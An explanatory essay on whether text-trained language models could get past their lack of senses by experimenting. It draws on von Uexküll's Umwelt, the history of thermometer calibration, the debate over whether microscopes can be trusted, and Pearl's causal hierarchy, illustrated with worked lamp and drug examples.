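# Can text-trained models overcome perceptual limits through experimentation and intervention?

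## Perceptual limits and what a text-trained model is

Perceptual limits are the bounds on what a creature can detect with its own senses. People have learned about atoms, X-rays and other things that nobody can see, hear or touch by building instruments and by changing things on purpose to see what happens. A text-trained language model is a computer program that has learned from written text alone. It has no senses, and people who write about such models disagree about whether experimenting could help one overcome that lack, as it helped humans overcome their own limits.

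### What human senses register

According to NASA's *Visible Light*, the cone cells in the human eye respond to electromagnetic radiation with wavelengths between about 380 nanometres, which looks violet, and about 700, which looks red. The eye does not detect radio waves, infrared, ultraviolet or X-rays, which are the same kind of radiation at other wavelengths. Even within the visible band, some things are too faint to see. The Sun's outer atmosphere, the corona, gives off so little visible light that the much brighter surface hides it except during a total eclipse.

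Humans can hear sounds from about 20 to 20,000 hertz (vibrations per second), but the upper limit falls with age. Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick (2001), in *The Audible Spectrum*, put it at 15,000 to 17,000 hertz for average adults. Some bats respond to tones as high as 200,000 hertz but have a lower limit of around 20,000, so they share no audible tones with an average adult. An object must measure at least about 100 micrometres (a tenth of a millimetre) for a person to see it without a microscope. A typical animal cell measures roughly 10 micrometres, according to OpenStax's *1.3 Types of Microorganisms*.

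Touch also has limited spatial resolution, as the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber showed with a pair of compasses. Two points more than a centimetre apart on the back of the neck feel like two. When the experimenter moves them down the back, the same distance apart, they seem to draw together until they feel like one. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934) retells this experiment in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* to support the broader claim that every animal lives among the things its own senses register, and that these differ from species to species.

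In an older translation of the same book, *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, von Uexküll invites readers to stand in a meadow and imagine a soap bubble around each creature, filled with whatever that creature perceives. Anyone who stepped into the bubble of a worm or a butterfly would find much of the familiar meadow gone and the rest rearranged. He called such a world an Umwelt, the German word for environment.

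He gives the tick as an example. The female has no eyes, but her light-sensitive skin guides her to the tip of a twig, where she waits. Mammals give off butyric acid from glands in their skin, and when the smell reaches her she lets go. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot and burrows in. Otherwise she has missed, and climbs back up. Experimenters found that ticks would drink any fluid of the right temperature through an artificial membrane. The colour of the mammal's coat, the noise it makes and the taste of its blood are not part of the tick's world.

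Von Uexküll described an Umwelt as made up of a perception world, which is everything the animal perceives, and an effect world, which is everything it brings about. He held that the two form one closed unit. When the tick drops, for example, her action brings about what she senses next, warmth or cold, and that determines what she does then. The philosopher Josef Pieper objected to applying the idea to people, arguing that reason lets humans live in the world at large, while plants and animals have only an Umwelt.

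### How a language model learns from text

A language model takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are short words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks, each of which the program handles as a number. The blog post *LLMs are stuck in Plato's cave* illustrates the task by asking readers to imagine waking up with no knowledge of anything, receiving the numbers 58, 2, 74, 578, and having to supply the next one. The model's weights determine the probabilities for a given text. These are adjustable numbers, and the models that most people use have billions of them.

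A model's weights are random before training, and so is its output. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes how developers feed the model the beginning of an existing passage and have it generate probabilities for the next token. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. This is meant to reduce the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The value of −log *p* is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

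Suppose a passage in a chemistry notebook begins "she stirred the powder into the water and it". An untrained model assigns "dissolved" no higher probability than "parliament". After training on many passages, it assigns most of the probability to words like "dissolved", "sank" and "fizzed". *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) reports a similar change in small models that students trained on texts of their own choosing. Within minutes, the output went from random characters to increasingly coherent text.

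A further phase, fine-tuning, adjusts the weights to make the model a better conversational partner. To produce a reply, the program picks a token with a fairly high probability, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time, including the user's question, any documents that came with it and the reply so far. The weights store what the model learned in training and normally stay fixed afterwards. The context window can hold new experimental results, such as a measurement from a minute ago, but the model can use them only while they remain in the window.

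The model senses nothing while it trains on existing text. Training corrects its predictions against the writer's next word, not against what the text describes, so if the writer of a lab notebook misread a beaker, training pushes the model towards the misreading. Tests of a text-only model are similarly confined to text. Trott points out in *Language models and the ineffable* that a researcher gives such a model a string of text and measures either a probability distribution over tokens or another string.

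The model does not act during this training either. *The Xeno Sutra* (2025), a paper about a religious text that a language model composed, mentions in passing that the model cannot select or prioritise what it learns from, because developers train it on the entire collection. Its predictions also don't change the text. Whatever probability the model gives to "dissolved", the next sentence in the notebook stays the same, whereas a chemist who guesses wrong can warm the water and try again.

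### Closed, connected and retrained models

What a language model could find out for itself depends on its set-up. One example is the question of whether white powder from a jar dissolves in a beaker of clear liquid.

A closed model has fixed weights and no tools, so it can only read a prompt and write a reply. If the user names the substances, say table salt and water, the model can correctly describe what happens when they are mixed, because many people have written it down. If the user can say only that one substance is a white powder, the model can list what common white powders do or explain how to run the test. The user may then run it and type in the outcome. In that case the user did the experiment, decided what to look at, and chose how to word the result.

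A text-trained model connected to software or equipment can send commands and read the results. To test whether a powder dissolves in a liquid, it could have a dispenser drop one gram into 100 millilitres, start a stirrer, and after five minutes request a reading from a sensor that measures the light passing through the beaker. The reading comes back as text, and "41 per cent of light transmitted" would suggest that some grains have not dissolved. The model could then have a heater warm the liquid by 20 degrees and repeat the test. Its weights do not change during these tests. The results are held in the context window, and once that text is gone, the model's predictions about the powder are the same as before the tests, unless someone saved the results and supplies them again.

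A retrained model is one whose weights developers have updated on the results of its own actions or experiments. After runs with a thousand combinations of powder and liquid, the training procedure would correct the model using what the sensor recorded in the beaker, much as it earlier used the next words in books. The model could then answer a question about one of those powders without a record of the run in its context window, and it might do better on a powder nobody had tried.

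These names describe set-ups, not products. Developers can run the same weights either closed or connected, and an experiment that a connected model runs may end up in its successor's training.

Most leading models of 2026 take images as well as text, so the text-only model is a limiting case. It helps isolate the question because it has no perceptual input, so if it arrives at a fact that was nowhere in its training text, it must have done so by inference or experiment. Even images supply only some of what people perceive. The missing inputs listed in *LLMs are stuck in Plato's cave* include touch, temperature, smell and taste, pain, the sense of where one's body is, continuous motion and, for most models, sound.

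Models trained on images and models trained on text also group the same things differently. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) looked up the nearest match to a photograph of a car in an image model, and the nearest match to the photograph's caption in a language model. The image model returned a car in the same pose, while the language model returned a caption about the same type of car, regardless of pose. Across the paper's tests, the two kinds of model agreed on broad categories but organised the finer differences within a category differently, and neither stronger language models nor richer captions closed the gap. The paper describes the two kinds of model as having overlapping Umwelten, a term borrowed from von Uexküll.

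### Plato's cave and two opposing answers

Much writing about language models compares them to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who have spent their lives in chains and take the shadows on a wall for the whole of reality, until one of them escapes and discovers the things outside. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) retells the story to explain a hopeful version of the comparison, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, training data are shadows on the wall, but models still recover better and better representations of the world outside. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), which describes a model trained on video and images together with text, is more pessimistic about text alone. It says that language models have become expert at describing the shadows without having seen any of the objects.

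*The Cave Allegory Revisited*, a blog post from early 2023, extends Plato's cave to GPT, the series of language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Humans are the prisoners watching shadows, and GPT is a blind oracle in a deeper cave who only hears them talk and always tries to predict the next syllable. The oracle still learns a lot about the world outside, because some model of that world helps it predict. (*AGI Is Not Multimodal*, an essay in The Gradient, calls it the most shocking result of next-token training that models come to reflect a human-like understanding of a world they have never observed as people do.) But the prisoners also talk about Middle Earth and dragons, and the oracle, unlike them, can't check such talk against the shadows. It must also work out from the words alone whether the speaker is a child telling a fairy tale or a chief executive addressing a company.

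One reader of the post objected that the allegory's chained prisoners can only watch, whereas humans can act on whatever they perceive, whether reality or shadow, and learn from what happens, even about things they cannot directly see or measure. The reader thought ChatGPT at the time resembled the prisoners because it did not yet interact with the world to learn. The post does not treat the oracle's place in the deeper cave as fixed, and it predicts that systems able to see the shadows or to act would have a clearer incentive to understand what is real.

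One view is that experiments can do little to take a text-trained model beyond its limits, because the model has only descriptions to work from and no access to what they describe. A description contains only what its writer noticed and had words for. *Beyond Language Modeling* calls text a lossy compression of reality, which means that part of the original is lost and cannot be restored from the text alone. *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024) gives a small example, in which models of that time seemed to have every descriptive fact about the letter H but had trouble with folding it along its horizontal axis. On this view, a model with laboratory equipment still receives the result of an experiment as text, a number with a unit, and can interpret that number only through what people have written about such numbers.

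The opposing answer is that humans also began with narrow senses and got beyond them by acting. Long before the microscope, some people supposed that living things too small to see spread disease. In 1675 Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, using a microscope, became the first to describe bacteria, according to a microbiology text from Oregon State University. People had not gained a new sense, and on this view even their existing senses deliver only signals to the brain. But they could change something, observe the result, and change something else. A connected model can do the same, unlike a closed one, and if it is retrained it can keep the results in its weights. One objection is that Leeuwenhoek already had an eye to look through the lens. Those who favour this answer can reply that a model also has an input, and can take in a reading of 41 per cent.

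## How instruments turn the imperceptible into a readout

### From a quantity to a reading

Many instruments convert what they detect into a completely different form. A Geiger counter, for example, detects ionising radiation, which people cannot feel. It contains a tube of gas with a high voltage across it. Radiation passing through the tube knocks electrons off some of the gas atoms. The voltage pulls these electrons towards a wire, and on the way they knock more electrons loose, producing a brief pulse of current. A circuit counts the pulses and shows the total for each minute on a display.

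Suppose the display shows 630 counts beside a piece of rock, and 30 after someone takes it away. The 30 comes from background radiation, so the rock accounts for about 600. If a reference sample of known activity adds 300 counts at the same distance, the rock is about twice as active, provided it gives off the same kind of radiation.

Other instruments work through the same steps. A quantity changes a detector, the instrument converts the change into a readout, and someone interprets the readout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes the reading, which describes the instrument's final state, from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object. In the counter example, 630 is a reading, and the claim that the rock is twice as active as the sample is an outcome. That claim depends on assumptions about the background, the distance and the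 sample, so the same readings can support a different outcome if the assumptions change.

The encyclopedia also gives a formula for how much information a reading *y* carries about a state *x*: log [*p*(*x* | *y*) / *p*(*x*)], where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the state before the reading and *p*(*x* | *y*) is its probability afterwards. Suppose a chemist thinks it 50 per cent likely that some powder in a beaker has not dissolved, and a light sensor's reading raises this to 95 per cent. Using logarithms to base 2, the reading carries about 0.93 bits. A broken sensor that gives the same reading for every beaker leaves the probability at 50 per cent, so its reading carries no information.

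In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), the philosopher Paul Humphreys describes three ways instruments can extend human senses. Extrapolation increases the range of an existing sense, as a telescope does for sight. Conversion turns what one sense can detect into a form suited to another, as when a sonar screen shows echoes as a picture. Augmentation gives access to properties that no human sense can detect, such as the proton spin that magnetic resonance imaging relies on. Some instruments combine these. The acoustic microscope, for example, sends sound far above the range of human hearing through a specimen and displays the result on a screen.

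A text-trained model has no senses for an instrument to extrapolate. If it is connected to equipment, it gets information about temperature and colour the way people get information about proton spin, through a readout that someone has learned to interpret.

### Calibrating the first thermometers

Suppose a glass tube of mercury has no markings. Someone stands it in melting ice, and the column settles at 40 millimetres. In steam from boiling water it settles at 240. If these points are 0 and 100 degrees, then 200 millimetres of mercury cover 100 degrees. Assuming that the column lengthens by the same amount for every degree, the temperature *T* for a column of length *L* is

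*T* = 100 × (*L* − 40) / (240 − 40).

A column of 100 millimetres therefore means 30 degrees.

That answer assumes that mercury expands evenly. The lengths in ice and steam fit equally well with *L* = 40 + 1.9*T* + 0.001*T*², where mercury expands slightly more per degree as it gets warmer. In that case, 100 millimetres would mean about 31 degrees. To find out which law is right, one would have to plot the column's length against temperatures between 0 and 100, which one would need a thermometer to measure.

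The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to laws). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, course notes on Chang's book of that name, gives the general form. Someone who cannot observe a quantity *X* infers it from an observable quantity *Y* using a law, *X* = *f*(*Y*). They cannot test the law directly, because that would require already knowing *X*.

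The fixed points do not depend on such a law, but establishing them also took care. Water can heat past its usual boiling point before it starts to boil. According to NYU, Henry Cavendish therefore advised exposing the thermometer only to the steam, in a closed vessel.

Thermometers filled with different liquids can agree at the fixed points of 0 and 100 but differ widely in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc reported an attempt to decide between the liquids by testing them at known temperatures. He reasoned that mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water must give a true temperature halfway between the two, which was 40 on his 80-degree scale. Mercury came closest at 38.6, followed by olive oil at 37.8, alcohol at 33.7 and water at 19.2.

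De Luc was delighted with mercury, but his calculation of the temperatures of water mixtures assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. According to NYU, John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. De Luc's experiment could not settle the disagreement because its result depended on the disputed assumption.

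In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare thermometers with almost no theory of heat. He asked only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, a requirement called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed it at high temperatures, because the glass also expands, and different kinds of glass expand differently. These are some of his readings in degrees Celsius, from NYU:

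| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

Air thermometers agreed with each other much more closely. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, and at the hottest point of the test they read 339.68 and 339.39. He decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100 degrees.

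Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that Regnault's work showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, but not that it was correct. Two clocks that run slow by the same amount also agree. Regnault did not establish that air expands linearly with temperature, and he tested the air thermometer only up to about 340 degrees. He also had to use a mercury thermometer inside his apparatus to measure the air temperature in some thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this because the tubes held little air and mercury was reliable enough at the low temperatures there.

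Comparability also assumes that a real property has only one value in a given situation. Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can prove this, but people can't accept as real a temperature that is both 354 and 360 degrees. The test could also have failed to single out one type of thermometer, either because two types passed while disagreeing with each other or because every type failed.

Chang's account of how people got past the circle starts with touch. People first sorted things from hot to cold by feel, then built devices that showed which of two things was hotter, and later added numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how each stage kept most of the earlier judgements and corrected some of them. For example, if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to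 the second. A thermometer gives a single reading for the bowl, so people trust it over their hands, though they would never have accepted it if its readings had contradicted what they felt with ice and steam.

### Why people believe instruments

Consistent readings do not settle whether the things scientists infer from them exist. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that someone who accepts a scientific theory need only believe what it implies about observable things, meaning things that unaided human senses can detect in suitable circumstances. *Grounded empiricism* (Votsis, 2025) gives the example of a crater on Europa, one of Jupiter's moons, which counts as observable because a person could, in principle, go there and look. Atoms are not observable in this sense, so van Fraassen recommends staying agnostic about whether they exist.

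Van Fraassen compares the trail behind a jet with the track that an electron leaves in a cloud chamber, a detector in which charged particles leave lines of droplets. Someone who sees the trail can look ahead of it and see the jet, but nobody can see the electron that way. The philosopher Grover Maxwell objected that there is no natural boundary between observable and unobservable things, since there are only small steps from looking through a windowpane to looking through spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope and a powerful one. Van Fraassen answers that "observable" is vague, like most words, but still usable because many things are clearly observable and many clearly are not.

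Van Fraassen thinks people are entitled to believe that an electron microscope's image exists, but not that it copies something in the specimen. He groups such images with rainbows, as "public hallucinations". Everyone can see and photograph a rainbow, but observers in different places see it at different spots in the sky, and there is no coloured arch behind it.

The philosopher Ian Hacking thinks this leaves out how people use the instrument (*Microscopes*; the main argument also appears in his essay *Do We See Through a Microscope?*). He accepts that microscopes weren't always trustworthy. The anatomist Xavier Bichat refused to have one in his laboratory in 1800, and Hacking considers that sensible, since the lenses of the time produced blurs and coloured fringes. In the 1860s microscopists were still debating whether certain globules, which were artifacts of the instrument, were part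 of living material.

Agreement between instruments that work in different ways is one reason to trust them. Blood platelets show small dots, called dense bodies, under a low-power electron microscope. Hacking's teacher, Richard Skaer, suspected the microscope was producing them. He fixed slices of platelets onto a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. Then he stained them with a fluorescent dye and photographed the same squares through a fluorescence microscope, which forms its image from light the dye gives off. The dots were in exactly the same places, and within five minutes of examining the photographs he knew he had been wrong.

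Electron beams and fluorescent light involve almost unrelated physics. If the instruments had produced the dots, two different processes would have to create the same false pattern repeatedly, which Hacking calls a preposterous coincidence. The argument doesn't depend on knowing what dense bodies are or having a correct theory of the microscope. Hacking gives the example of field emission microscope images of ring-shaped molecules, which people first explained as something like shadows and later as diffraction. They kept trusting the images after the explanation changed.

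Hacking's second argument uses the grid. A draughtsman draws it large in pen and ink and letters its squares. The makers then shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible to the naked eye, but almost any kind of microscope shows the same letters in the same squares. Because people made the grid with this pattern, Hacking concludes that microscopes show it as it is.

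People also act on what they see. A biologist can watch a fine glass needle pass through the wall of a cell and then, by turning a screw on a large plunger, watch fluid come out at the tip. Hacking thinks that people learn to see with a microscope by doing such things, as divers learn to see under water by swimming around. (He argues along similar lines about electrons, which physicists use as tools.)

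Votsis reports that van Fraassen responds to the grid by saying people dispute whether anyone really succeeded in making the object that way. Votsis finds this baffling, but the objection has some merit, because Hacking calls the manufacturing process reliable partly because people can check its products with a microscope. This is circular if one doubts the microscope. The circle is much wider than it would be with a single instrument, however, since a dozen kinds of microscope give the same result, and the sceptic must explain why they all go wrong together.

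Agreement between instruments can mislead when they share a source of error. For about two decades, biologists took mesosomes for real structures in bacteria, but they were produced by the chemicals used to fix the specimens. Two very different microscopes could both have shown mesosomes if the specimens for each had been prepared that way. Researchers discovered the error by freezing the bacteria instead.

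Votsis looks for a position between van Fraassen's and full belief in everything that successful theories mention. He keeps the empiricist rule that claims about what exists must rest on observation, but asks what makes the senses worth trusting. He answers that any detector, including the senses, must meet certain conditions in at least some actual circumstances. It must be likely to produce similar outputs for similar things and different outputs for different things within some range, and its outputs must help people predict the world and deal with it successfully. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is consistent, but it fails because it gives the same reading at different temperatures.

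Eyes, Geiger counters and electron microscopes usually meet these conditions. Votsis cites an analysis of kidney biopsies in which electron microscopy was essential or influential for the diagnosis in about three quarters of cases. He therefore counts atoms as observable, but not things that scientists accept on purely theoretical grounds. He says it is still undecided whether dark matter counts as observable.

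The third condition matters most, because nobody can check whether two things are similar without using some detector. Votsis admits this and relies on success in prediction and action instead. Van Fraassen could reply that a theory may succeed in everything people can observe and still be wrong about the rest. Votsis's conditions do not rule that out, but they do not rule out the same kind of error for eyesight either, and van Fraassen accepts eyesight. Van Fraassen therefore has to explain why one detector deserves belief when another with the same record does not, and being part of a human body seems a weak reason.

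### Whether inherited calibration is enough

When an instrument's readout is a number, such as "30 degrees", a model connected to the instrument can receive it as text as easily as a chemist can read it off a display. Images must first be converted into text. For a text-only model to repeat Skaer's comparison, software would have to turn each photograph into a list of positions, and the model could then check whether the two lists match.

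Thermometer readings depend on earlier human observations in which the model took no part. People first felt that some things were hotter than others. Much later, to calibrate a thermometer, someone had to see that the ice was melting and that the mercury had stopped moving. The philosopher Jody Azzouni argues that an instrument is reliable only through a link to reliable observation. If he is right, a model that is connected to instruments but has no senses depends on people for the meaning of every reading.

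Votsis denies that the link is necessary. He points out that instruments and computers now do much of the checking of other instruments, and that people could hardly do it unaided at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. He also allows for communities of inquirers with purely artificial members, as long as someone in the community has a detector that meets his conditions. This is a good reply about present-day science, but it does not show that a system without senses could have built the first thermometer. A text-trained model does not have to do that, because people have already done it and written down how.

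Scientists also inherit their calibrations. A chemist who buys a thermometer relies on a manufacturer who compared it with a standard, which a laboratory had compared with a better one. Hardly any chemist has repeated Regnault's experiments. Most astronomers did not calibrate the James Webb Space Telescope, and Votsis observes that its images make distant space available even to people who have no access to it. If inheriting a calibration prevented a model from learning anything through instruments, most scientists couldn't learn anything through them either.

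Van Fraassen would distinguish the chemist from the text-trained model. Every chain of standards a chemist relies on ends in something humans can observe, and the chemist is human. Van Fraassen allows that people could enlarge the community whose senses determine what is observable, for instance by deciding to treat some other animals as persons. But a text-trained model would bring no unaided senses to that community, so on his view it could at most rely on what humans observe.

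A chemist whose thermometer reads 20 degrees in a pan of boiling water can see the bubbles and feel the steam, and will get another thermometer. A connected model with only that probe receives the number 20 and nothing else. It could still run Regnault's test, which needs only numbers, by having equipment place two thermometers of the same type in the same bath and comparing their readings at several temperatures. It could also look for one of the fixed points. While ice melts in well-stirred water, the temperature stays almost constant although heat is going in, so the readings level off.

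Each of these checks ends in another readout, so if a probe has slipped out of the bath, the model needs a further reading to detect it. Human checks end in sensations, which on Votsis's view are also the outputs of detectors. But people bring their senses to every experiment without planning to, and often notice faults that nobody thought to look for, whereas a model has only the detectors that someone connected.

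Retraining a model on an instrument's results can make a calibration error permanent. If a sensor always reads two degrees high and developers train the model on a thousand of its results, the model will learn to predict temperatures two degrees too high. More runs with the same sensor would seem to confirm those predictions, and only a comparison with a different instrument would reveal the mistake.

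A closed model learns about calibration only from text. It can convert 100 millimetres to 30 degrees, explain why the conversion assumes even expansion, and detect that two readings a user types in differ by six degrees. Someone else would have to put both thermometers in another bath to find out which one is wrong.

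## Why intervening shows what watching cannot

Accurate readings can show that two quantities change together, but not whether one affects the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer, whose reading is correlated with storms. Someone could record this a thousand times with a well-calibrated barometer and still not know whether the falling needle causes storms. They could find out by moving the needle by hand on fine days. No storms would follow, because a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

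Recording the needle's position is an observation, while moving the needle is an intervention. An intervention sets a quantity from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Air pressure is a confounder, a common cause that makes two quantities vary together although neither affects the other. A closed model can only read about this intervention, but a connected model could perform it if the needle had a motor. Developers could then retrain a model on the outcomes.

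### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a box has two lamps, X and Y. Once a minute, either both come on or both stay off, each about half the time. In world A, a hidden device tosses a fair coin, U, every minute and uses the result to control both lamps. In world B, the coin controls only lamp X, and lamp Y has a light sensor that turns it on whenever X is lit.

Someone who only watches the lamps cannot tell which world they are in, however long they watch, because every possible record has the same probability in both worlds.

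Now the person cuts the wire from the device to lamp X and connects the lamp to a battery, so that X stays on whatever the coin does. In world B, the sensor detects the light and Y comes on every time. In world A, the coin still controls Y, so Y comes on only half the time. A single trial in which Y stays off rules out world B. If Y comes on in all ten of ten trials, world A remains possible, but the probability of that result in world A is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. Someone who had thought the two worlds equally likely should now be about 99.9 per cent sure of world B.

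Which lamp the person powers also matters. In a world C, the coin controls lamp Y, and lamp X copies Y. Powering X would not distinguish this world from A, since Y would come on half the time in both. The person would have to power Y instead and watch X.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for this difference. It starts from a structural causal model, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define as having four parts. There are background variables, whose causes lie outside the model, and the variables that the model is meant to explain. Each variable to be explained has a function that fixes its value from other variables. Finally, there is a probability for each combination of background values. With 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the functions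 for the two worlds are:

World A: *X* ← *U*, *Y* ← *U*

World B: *X* ← *U*, *Y* ← *X*

In both, *U* is 1 with probability 0.5. *Y* ← *X* means that the value of *X* determines the value of *Y*, but changing *Y* does not change *X*.

The do-operator represents an intervention. Writing do(*X* = 1) means replacing the function for *X* with the constant 1 and leaving the other functions alone. World A becomes *X* ← 1, *Y* ← *U*, and world B becomes *X* ← 1, *Y* ← *X*. The probability of an outcome after an intervention is the total probability of the background values that lead to it under the altered functions.

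*P*(*Y* = 1 | *X* = 1) is the probability that lamp Y is on during a minute when lamp X happens to be on. It is 1 in both worlds. *P*(*Y* = 1 | do(*X* = 1)) is the probability that lamp Y is on when someone has switched lamp X on. It is 0.5 in world A and 1 in world B.

The two probabilities can also support opposite conclusions, as in an invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues. A quarter of the patients with a disease have a natural resistance to it. All of these resistant patients survive if they take a certain drug, compared with 70 per cent if they don't. Among the other patients, none survive with the drug and 30 per cent survive without it. Doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure and withhold it from the rest. Nearly all the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and none of the others do.

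In the records, 74 per cent of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32 per cent of those who did not. But if a health official gave the drug to everyone, only 25 per cent would survive, and if nobody got it, 40 per cent would. The difference between 74 and 32 per cent is not the effect of the drug, because about three quarters of the patients who took it were resistant. The doctors were prescribing well, since their choices keep about 44 per cent of all patients alive, more than giving the drug to everyone or to nobody would.

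### Pearl's three levels and the causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl's causal hierarchy sorts questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. The drug example has a different answer at each level:

| Level | Question | In symbols | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How many of those who took the drug survived? | *P*(*Y* = 1 \| *X* = 1) | 74% |
| Doing | How many would survive if everyone took it? | *P*(*Y* = 1 \| do(*X* = 1)) | 25% |
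| Imagining | Of those who went without it and died, how many would have survived with it? | *P*(*Y*ₓ₌₁ = 1 \| *X* = 0, *Y* = 0) | 2% |

Nobody can test the last answer directly, because the patients are dead. A trial on other patients may not settle such a question either. If half the patients survive in both the treated and untreated groups, the treatment may do nothing, or it may save the half who would have died without it and kill the half who would have lived. Both possibilities predict the same trial results. But a treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case and lived without the treatment in the second. Choosing between these two answers requires knowledge of the functions themselves, or of some of their properties, according to *3 layer causal hierarchy*.

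Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that information from one level is almost never enough to answer every question at a higher level. The theorem assumes that a structural causal model describes the system, that there are finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values, and that no variable indirectly causes itself. The functions in the model can take any form.

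"Almost never" here means with probability zero. A dart that lands at random on a line from 0 to 1 has zero probability of hitting exactly 0.5, even though 0.5 is on the line. Likewise, a model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one in which a lower level determines everything above it. Exceptions exist, such as some models with deterministic relationships. The laws of nature are not picked at random, so this result does not establish that exceptions are rare in practice.

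There are no exceptions, however, between seeing and doing. Whatever the true model is, some other model gives the same observations but different results under intervention. If the observed quantities depend on each other, a model like world A can reproduce the whole pattern with a hidden common cause, without any observed quantity affecting another. If they look unrelated, one may still affect another. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a case in which treatment and recovery are statistically independent in the observed data, although giving everyone the treatment would raise the recovery rate from 50 to 75 per cent. The extra recoveries come from a type of patient who never gets the treatment without the intervention.

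More observations of the same kind do not close this gap. According to *The Causal Description Gap* (2026), it remains in one family of models even with infinite observational data. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) give an example in which the students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. A larger sample would confirm the pattern but would not show that struggling students should work less.

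### What observations can show with the help of assumptions

The theorem is about data without causal assumptions. Adding some can be enough. In the drug example, suppose someone knows that blood pressure is the only thing that influences both who gets the drug and who survives, apart from the resistance behind the blood pressure itself. They can then compare treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure, and weight the results by how common each blood pressure is. In symbols, with *z* for blood pressure, this is

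*P*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) *P*(*z*), summed over the values of *z*.

About 23.75 per cent of patients have high blood pressure, and all of those who take the drug survive. Of the patients with normal blood pressure who take it, only 1.6 per cent survive. The formula gives the survival rate if everyone took the drug as 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016, or 25 per cent, without anyone having to run the experiment. The same calculation gives the correct survival rate if nobody took it, 40 per cent.

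But this result depends on the assumption. Bareinboim and colleagues construct another model with exactly the same observations in which the drug has no effect. In that model, whatever makes a doctor depart from the usual rule also affects survival. The formula would still give 25 and 40 per cent, but the true figure would be 44 per cent whatever doctors prescribed. The records fit both models equally well, so someone has to know how doctors make their decisions, or run a trial, to tell which is right.

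Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for turning expressions that contain "do", which marks an intervention, into expressions that can be computed from observations. If an effect can be worked out from observations and a causal diagram, a map of which variables directly affect which, some sequence of these rules will derive it. Sometimes no sequence exists. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with the same diagram and the same observations in which, because of a hidden confounder, the probability of an outcome after an intervention is 1/8 in one and 5/8 in the other.

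Under fairly mild assumptions, observations can reveal part of the causal diagram, but search methods usually find several diagrams that fit the data equally well. For example, a chain from X through Z to Y can produce the same data as one from Y through Z to X.

A diagram without data is not enough either. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025), which also applies the theorem to language models, points out that causal assumptions alone leave the results of interventions undetermined. For example, an arrow from drug to survival does not show how many patients would survive. A review on Columbia University's statistics blog, *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), agrees with Pearl that arrows give the direction of an effect and statistics give its size, but the reviewer doubts that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct.

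One reason for doubt is that do(*X* = *x*) does not specify how to set *X*. People can lose ten kilograms by dieting, exercising or falling ill, and the effects on their health will differ, so "What happens if we set weight to 70 kilograms?" has no single answer until someone chooses a method.

### What makes a manipulation a proper intervention

The philosopher James Woodward gives conditions that the method must meet. Suppose an experimenter does something, *I*, to change *X* and see whether *Y* changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *I* is an intervention on *X* with respect to *Y* if:

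1. *I* is the only cause of *X*, so that the usual causes of *X* no longer affect it.
2. *I* does not affect *Y* by any route that bypasses *X*.
3. Nothing that causes *I* also affects *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*.
4. *I* leaves the other causes of *Y* unchanged, except for any that lie on the path from *I* through *X* to *Y*.

In a drug trial, *I* is the experimenter's assignment of patients to groups, *X* is whether a patient takes the drug, and *Y* is recovery. Controls, randomisation and blinding each deal with a different way the trial can go wrong.

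A control group goes without the drug but otherwise gets the same treatment over the same period. Some patients recover by themselves, and better food on the ward might help everyone. These influences affect both groups, so they cancel out when the experimenter compares recovery rates. The lamp experiment also needs a control, because cutting the wire might itself disturb the device and make Y come on. The person could check by cutting the wire and connecting X to a flat battery.

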